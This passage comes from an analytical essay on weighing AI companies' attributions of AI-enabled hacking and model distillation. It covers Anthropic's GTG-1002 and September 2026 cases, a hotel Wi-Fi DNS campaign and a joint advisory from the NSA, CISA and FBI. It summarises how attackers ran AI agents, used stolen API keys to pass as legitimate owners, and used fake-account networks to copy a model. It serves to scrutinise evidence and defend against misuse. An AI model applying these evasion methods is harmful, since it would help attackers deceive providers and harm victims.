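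Under Unit 42's rules, blaming a country would put this case at the third level. Anthropic mapped the operation in the ten days after detecting it, far less than six months. But Unit 42 allows faster promotion when analysts have an exceptional amount of good data, and Anthropic had records of what the group did on Claude, so the short period isn't a serious objection. The bigger problem for readers is that Anthropic published almost nothing about two corners of the diamond, the infrastructure and the people. It described the other two, the types of victim and the group's capability, but the capability consisted mostly of free tools, which Unit 42 treats as weak evidence of identity.

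The table gives the grades that a fairly generous outsider might assign to Klein's reasons. The B reflects minor doubts about Anthropic as a source, given its mistake about the request rate. The last column contains likelihood ratios. If state hackers are twice as likely as the other suspects to keep office hours, for example, that clue has a ratio of 2 and doubles the odds that a state was responsible. Nobody has measured these ratios for GTG-1002, so the numbers here are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

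| Klein's reason | Grade | Who else it would fit | Invented ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours, no weekends | B2 | A contractor, or criminals who treat hacking as a job | 2 |
| No activity on a Chinese holiday | B2 | Almost anyone who works to a Chinese calendar | 1.25 |
| Targets that suit the ministry | B3 | A contractor looking for buyers, or another state | 2 |
| Overlap with known Chinese groups | B6 | Depends on what overlapped | 2 to 20 |

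It is difficult to rule out a contractor. "State-sponsored" would still be correct if a private firm hacked these targets on a ministry's orders, but wrong if the firm stole the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards. The hours and the targets might look the same in both cases.

Ordinary criminals fit the evidence less well, because they would have less reason to attack government agencies and chemical manufacturers, or to sort stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic also wrote that evidence suggested the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Criminals do sell access to each other, but handing it to other teams sounds more like a large organisation. The group's working hours can't exclude criminals from Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines or Western Australia, which share China's time zone.

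Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers "did want to be seen". Saade argued that a Chinese state group that wanted secrecy would probably have built its own system instead of using a major American model whose owner was likely to notice. Perhaps China was showing the United States what it could do. That would change the motive, but China would still be responsible. Somebody else could also have wanted to be mistaken for China, although Saade did not propose this. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* tells analysts to assume that some of the signals they find are deliberately misleading. An impostor could easily work Beijing office hours, but copying the infrastructure of a real Chinese group would be harder.

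Neither theory is needed to explain why the hackers chose Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes many other hackers, including suspected state groups, who used Claude despite the risk that Anthropic would notice. They may simply have found it useful.

### How much depends on the unpublished overlap

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a state was behind the operation, or odds of 1 to 4, because most people who misuse AI for hacking aren't spies. The first three clues in the table multiply the odds by 2 × 1.25 × 2, which is 5. The odds become 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%, which is only just "likely" on the ICD 203 scale.

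If the overlap was a server that only one known Chinese group had ever used, the ratio might be 20, which would make the odds 25 to 1, or about 96% ("almost certain"). If many kinds of hackers rented servers from the same hosting company, the ratio might be 2, and the probability would be about 71%, only "likely". A reader who started from even odds would get about 83% without the overlap and 99% if the server had been used by only that one group.

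The holiday has a low ratio because people who keep Chinese office hours probably take Chinese holidays off too, so giving it full weight would count much of the same evidence twice. All of the ratios would be lower if the main alternative explanation were an impostor, who would plant the obvious clues.

So Anthropic may have had good grounds for high confidence, but the reasons Klein made public aren't enough for a reader to share that confidence. Anthropic could help without publishing an address by saying whether the overlapping infrastructure was exclusive to one group, how many separate overlaps there were, and which rival explanations it considered.

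### The wording of the accusation

In its web announcement of the case on 13 November 2025, Anthropic said it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The full report instead stated this as fact, describing an operation "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group", and gave no confidence level. A copy of the report dated 16 November has the same wording.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have added the confidence level to the announcement later. Its log of edits on 14 November lists only an extra link and the corrected request rate. SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a column the security executive Mike Bell wrote within a day of publication, quotes both "high confidence" and the uncorrected rate. Readers who opened the longer, more technical document therefore got the less careful version of the attribution. Bell noticed that it also left out how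 Anthropic had reached its conclusion.

Later descriptions make weaker claims. In September 2026 Anthropic referred to the same case as "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may be loose phrasing rather than a change of mind, but Anthropic didn't explain the difference. ICD 203 would have required a government analyst to do so. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* blames "a likely China nexus espionage actor". This is closer to what the public evidence supports because it expresses some doubt and claims only a connection to China.

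### Two students in Hunan

In one case in the September 2026 report, the evidence about individuals is much better than the evidence about a state. Anthropic described GTG-10007 as a "sustained espionage operation" by Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. It identified two of them as undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

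The group ran AI agents around the clock to search for unknown flaws in security products, and one of these searches identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen other agents collected public material, including US military web pages and contract postings, which the group turned into digests in the style of intelligence reports. The group also scanned government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

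The break-ins don't fit the other signs that this was espionage for a state. Anthropic wrote that, despite the foreign targets, the group "concentrated hands-on efforts exclusively on domestic China victims". That seems to conflict with another passage in the report, where Anthropic says the group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Perhaps the AI agents did that without a human at the keyboard, but Anthropic doesn't explain.

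If accurate, the details about the students are specific enough to support an attribution to individuals. Very few people share the same university department, past internship and current job application, and investigators with access to university or company records could check these details. Anthropic didn't explain how it learned them, so an outsider can't rule out a mistake or a false identity.

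They are much weaker evidence about whether the Chinese state was involved. A government might employ students, or hire a contractor that does. But two students who wanted jobs in offensive security would also have good reasons to find flaws, build impressive tools and practise on nearby companies. They might also have hoped to sell the flaws or the data. That the victims were Chinese counts somewhat against foreign intelligence work, though a state can also spy at home. The collection of military material counts in favour of it, but anybody can download public web pages.

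Anthropic said that GTG-10007's collection matched "state intelligence priorities", but never said that the Chinese government directed GTG-10007. The quoted phrase describes the subject matter of the collection without identifying who it was for. Under Unit 42's labels, UNK seems a better fit than STA. Readers who see "espionage" next to "Chinese-speaking" may still assume that the government was responsible.

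### What an AI company can see, and what misleads it

GTG-10007 also shows why an AI company can sometimes identify people whom a security firm would know only as a cluster of activity. People tell a chatbot about their jobs, paste in their own files and ask for help with their mistakes. Besides these conversations, the company may have the user's registration details, payment records and IP addresses.

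Criminals also give themselves away like this. One French-speaking hacker in the September 2026 report, whom Anthropic linked to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, used three aliases and exposed a server's address and the access codes for several Telegram bots. Unit 42 considers such slips valuable for attribution, especially repeated ones.

But account records can also point to the wrong person. A proxy, a machine that passes on somebody else's traffic, hides where the user is. An API key is a code that lets a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. If a hacker steals one, the records are even more misleading, because the name, payment details and billing address all belong to the victim. Anthropic lists this "cover" as one of the attractions of stolen keys, since the activity appears to be the legitimate owner's. Lin makes the same point about stolen passwords by comparing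 the problem to a road accident, where identifying the car that hit a pedestrian doesn't tell the police who was driving.

Several groups in the September 2026 report worked this way. GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a program that looked for keys people had accidentally published, then switched between them so the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

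This creates a problem even at the lowest level of attribution. If an AI company groups activity by account, it could mistake one hacker with twenty stolen keys for twenty small users, or twenty strangers who buy access from the same illegal reseller for one busy group. Anthropic evidently separated the thieves from the owners in the cases it published, but it didn't describe its method, so readers can't tell how often that method fails. A careful misuse report would at least say whether the attackers used their own accounts and which parts of the attribution depend on account records.

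Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI now lets individuals do work that used to take a skilled team. It found that GTG-1002's way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including people working alone.

This weakens an argument readers could easily draw from the original report, which called the group "well-resourced" and compared the scale of its work to that of a state's campaigns. It doesn't undermine Klein's own case against China, since he didn't give sophistication as a reason. But it would weaken part of a case like APT1 if somebody made it today. In 2013 Mandiant could reasonably argue that only a large organisation could have run so many intrusions for so many years. An analyst who saw the same volume of work today would have to consider whether a few people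 with AI agents could have done it.

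## Checking for independent confirmation

After examining a company's own evidence, the reader needs to find out who else reported the activity, what data they used, and whether they first heard about it from the company.

Checking for independence guards against circular reporting, in which a claim seems better supported because a second source repeats it, when that source got it from the first. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an AI company privately tells a security firm that certain hackers use its model. The security firm writes that the hackers use AI, and the AI company later cites the security firm. Readers now have two reports, but only the AI company saw any evidence.

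### How often two firms see the same thing

It seems natural to expect that several firms would notice a real attack. Two studies suggest that they often don't.

*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators that two leading threat intelligence firms sold to their customers. It found almost no overlap between the two firms, or between either firm and four large free lists. Even for 22 attacker groups that both firms said they tracked, the average overlap was 2.5 to 4%. When both firms listed an indicator, the second firm listed it about a month after the first, on average.

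In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li and colleagues (2019) looked at 47 lists of IP addresses and 8 lists of file hashes from free and commercial sources. They also found little overlap, even between lists meant to cover the same kind of threat.

Another firm's silence is usually weak evidence against a claim. Suppose a reader thinks a report has an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. If a second firm would notice a real campaign and report it publicly only 4% of the time, its silence multiplies the odds by 0.96, and the probability falls to about 79%. (The 4% is only illustrative, because it comes from a study of indicators rather than whole campaigns.) If the second firm ran the email service that the hackers attacked, it might have a 50% chance of noticing and reporting the campaign, and its silence would lower the probability to 67%.

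A match can be much stronger evidence, because two firms are unlikely to list the same obscure server by accident. The reader still has to check that one firm didn't copy the listing from the other.

### The hotel Wi-Fi campaign

The best-supported hacking case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is probably GTG-20006, the Russian group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware. Two other companies had already written about part of what seems to be the same operation.

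Many hotels make guests go through a captive portal, the sign-in page that appears when they join the Wi-Fi. On 23 July 2026, Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues at the security firm ReliaQuest reported in *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi* that attackers had taken over the equipment behind these pages in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia. The researchers found that the attackers had tampered with DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses, so a guest who tried to reach a Microsoft website could end up on the attackers' server instead.

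Eight days later, Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) described the same campaign and credited ReliaQuest with reporting part of it. Microsoft's list includes all four domains and all three IP addresses on ReliaQuest's. Microsoft clearly had its own data, because it had first seen one of the addresses on 28 April and one of the domains on 14 May, while ReliaQuest had traced the activity back only to June. Microsoft also listed three more IP addresses and the hashes of two malicious programs. It may have learned of one domain from ReliaQuest, since it reported first seeing that domain on 23 July.

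Anthropic published its account on 10 September. The table compares the three.

| | Capraro and colleagues, 23 July | Microsoft, 31 July | Anthropic, 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | None described | CornFlake and ChocoShell, with a control panel called FruitStone | PowerChrome, WUEngine, CloudSyncSvc and others |
| Attackers' use of AI | Not mentioned | In "a significant portion" of operations | At every stage |
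| Who did it | Methods similar to APT28's, but no attribution | Part of Midnight Blizzard | "Consistent with public reporting" on Midnight Blizzard |

Anthropic wrote that the group had broken into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used stolen administrator credentials to change the DNS records. This fits what the others suspected. Capraro and colleagues had guessed, with low-to-medium confidence, that the attackers got in through weak or reused administrator passwords. Microsoft had noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems, which suggested that the attackers had access to a shared service. Anthropic had read Microsoft's report, but the figure of three companies isn't in it, so the figure probably came from Anthropic's own records.

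The malware names don't match, but companies often invent their own. CornFlake installed itself under the name "Cloud Sync Service", and its operators controlled it from a page labelled "CloudSync Console", so it is probably the program that Anthropic calls CloudSyncSvc. Matching file hashes would confirm this. Anthropic's report of iPhone malware still needs a second source, because Microsoft described only Windows malware and signs that the group was targeting Android phones.

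The evidence about AI is less independent than it looks. Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their "collaboration and support during this investigation", so its statement about "a significant portion" of operations could have come partly from them. The only evidence of its own that Microsoft described was ChocoShell's tidy, heavily commented code, which made it think the author "might" have used AI. Microsoft didn't say which model the group used.

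### Which Russians?

The three companies also disagreed somewhat about who was responsible. APT28, also called Fancy Bear, works for Russian military intelligence and is the group that CrowdStrike blamed for the howitzer app. The US and UK governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to a different agency, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR).

Capraro and colleagues wrote that the methods resembled those of an earlier APT28 campaign against home and office routers, but that they had found no shared servers or code. They also noted that these attackers redirected all traffic instead of selecting it by keyword, which might mean they were less skilled or less careful than APT28. Four days later, Lagonsin (2026) used the headline *APT28-linked campaign hijacks hotel Wi-Fi for logins*, which made a firmer connection than ReliaQuest had. Microsoft's report would then have surprised anyone who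 had read only the headline.

Microsoft considered the resemblance to APT28 but decided against attributing the hacking to that group. It relied on similarities to another part of Midnight Blizzard that it already tracked, including how the hackers tricked people into approving a sign-in, how they took email from Microsoft accounts, and whom they targeted. Outsiders can't fully check these similarities, but Microsoft at least gave reasons for choosing one Russian agency over another.

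Anthropic's agreement adds little independent confirmation. Anthropic had some evidence of its own that the group was Russian, including a Russian-speaking operator and a strong interest in Ukraine's government and military drones. But those targets would suit military intelligence at least as well as the SVR. Anthropic cited public reporting for the link to Midnight Blizzard. That reporting presumably includes Microsoft's, and Microsoft had worked with Anthropic before publishing.

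A reader can treat the hotel campaign itself as independently confirmed by ReliaQuest and Microsoft. The attribution to Midnight Blizzard is mostly Microsoft's judgement, and the detailed account of what AI did comes only from Anthropic.

### Two cases that began outside the AI company

Volexity's October 2025 report offers better support for a claim about AI. Volexity studied emails and malware that a China-linked group, which it called UTA0388, had sent to its targets. The emails, often from invented people at invented organisations, were part of why Volexity suspected the group had used a language model. OpenAI's report, published at almost the same time, linked UTA0388 to accounts that had used ChatGPT for phishing emails and help with malware.

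Volexity inferred the use of AI from what the targets received, while OpenAI saw what the users had typed. These kinds of evidence are different enough that an error in one would probably not affect the other. But OpenAI used Volexity's label for the group, so it evidently knew of Volexity's work. Outsiders can't tell how much each company knew about the other's findings before reaching its own conclusion.

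Anthropic's investigation of GTG-04001 began with a tip, which it credited to INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, researchers who investigate the Russian mercenary company Wagner. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, had used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and to write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The researchers had already reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

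These researchers didn't get their information about the station from Anthropic, and anybody in Bangui can listen to its broadcasts, so this is one of the easier cases to believe. Anthropic added that the researchers had "independently confirmed" the identities of the people involved. But the researchers' tip had started Anthropic's investigation, so they and Anthropic may not have identified these people separately. Anthropic is also the only source for what the user asked Claude to do, including forging government documents.

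Anthropic went further and called the operation "Russian state-directed". It linked the user to Politology, a branch of Wagner's influence work that it said was "assessed to have come under the control" of the SVR in late 2023. It didn't say who made that assessment.

### Copying Claude

Governments have publicly supported one of Anthropic's accusations, which concerns distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through networks of fake accounts. Anthropic attributed these campaigns "with high confidence". By its count, Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and Moonshot AI for more than 23 million.

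Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications, and CISA handles civilian cybersecurity for the US government. The three agencies named six companies, five of which are also on Anthropic's list: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.AI, which Anthropic calls Zhipu. The sixth was StepFun, which Anthropic did not name. Anthropic's list also includes Xiaomi and SenseTime.

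It is hard to tell whether the agencies had evidence of their own, and at least part of their advisory seems to repeat what Anthropic had already reported. Their company-by-company accusations cite only one source, DeepSeek's own paper on its training costs. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the advisory refers to industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of fake accounts. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had reported about 24,000 such accounts in February. SecureWorld also highlights the agencies' claim that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which Anthropic had also said in February.

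Other parts suggest more sources. The agencies described copying from OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Anthropic's, so they weren't relying on Anthropic alone. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, where OpenAI couldn't monitor its use. The agencies don't say how they learned of this. They might have intercepted messages or had an informant, but they might also have read it in a published paper or heard it from a cloud company.

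The advisory also appears to contain a mistake. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of V3 and got the period wrong. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason to check a government's details as carefully as a company's.

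On 27 July, before the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had copied American models, while arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). After the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment. The denials include no technical rebuttal, and the companies' silence could have many explanations.

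Other companies' reports also support the general claim. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024, and that Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Google and Anthropic each have logs of their own models, so their observations are separate, though both companies benefit if the US government treats Chinese competitors as thieves. Large-scale unauthorised copying therefore seems likely. Anthropic's exact counts remain unconfirmed, because only Anthropic can count the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba.

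The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is weaker. They wrote that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered it, and SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction.

### Has anyone confirmed GTG-1002?

As of early December 2026, more than a year after Anthropic's announcement, no victim or government appears to have publicly confirmed an attack by GTG-1002.

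An Anthropic employee testified about the case to a US House committee in December 2025, but the testimony isn't independent confirmation because it repeated Anthropic's own findings. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page lists an advisory from 8 October 2026 about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combine automated and hands-on tools. The title could refer to GTG-1002 or to many other Chinese groups. To count as confirmation, an advisory would need to connect its evidence to this particular campaign, for example through the same servers or the same victims in September 2025.

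This silence should probably count only a little against Anthropic. Anthropic says only a few organisations were broken into, and victims often keep quiet, especially when the intruders are spies rather than extortionists. Anthropic also shared its indicators only in private, so most security firms couldn't search for the group in their own records. But the firms and agencies that did receive them could have said publicly that they found a match, and a year is a long time for none of them to do so. They may have promised confidentiality, or found nothing.

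### Checking what only the company holds

Other AI companies hold some of the missing evidence. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about copying through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They could use the same channel to test each other's claims. Anthropic wrote that Zhipu had also tried to copy the top model of another leading US company, and that the studio behind the fake dating apps used other companies' models for some of its work. Those companies could check their own logs and announce what they find.

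Such an announcement would be most convincing if the second company explained what it had known before Anthropic contacted it. The sharing happens in private, so it doesn't yet help the public. In their advisory, the agencies call for wider sharing that would include cloud companies and services that resell access to many models. But SecureWorld notes that they don't say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have.

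Victims can already make statements. A company that GTG-1002 broke into could confirm the date and the servers involved without revealing what it lost. That would settle whether an attack took place, but not how much of it Claude carried out.

Court cases can reveal more because the other side can challenge the evidence. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen API keys to get around the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service, and it later named several of the defendants. American companies have so far preferred lobbying to lawsuits over the copying of their models. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that this was because neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation. State hackers are unlikely to appear in court, so even an indictment like the one against the officers of Unit 61398 may never lead to a trial.

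Independent auditors could check more than other outside sources, but audits of misuse reports are still a proposal. An auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read a sample of the original conversations, and publish a short opinion on whether they support the report. For GTG-1002, the auditor could recalculate the 80 to 90% figure and explain what Anthropic had counted. The auditor should choose the sample, because a company could leave out conversations where Claude failed or a human did most of the work.

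Twitter set a partial precedent in 2018, when it began publishing large archives of posts from accounts it had linked to state influence operations, which outside researchers then analysed. An AI company couldn't safely publish users' hacking conversations in the same way, because they may contain working attack code and victims' passwords. But it could let a few vetted researchers read them on its own premises.
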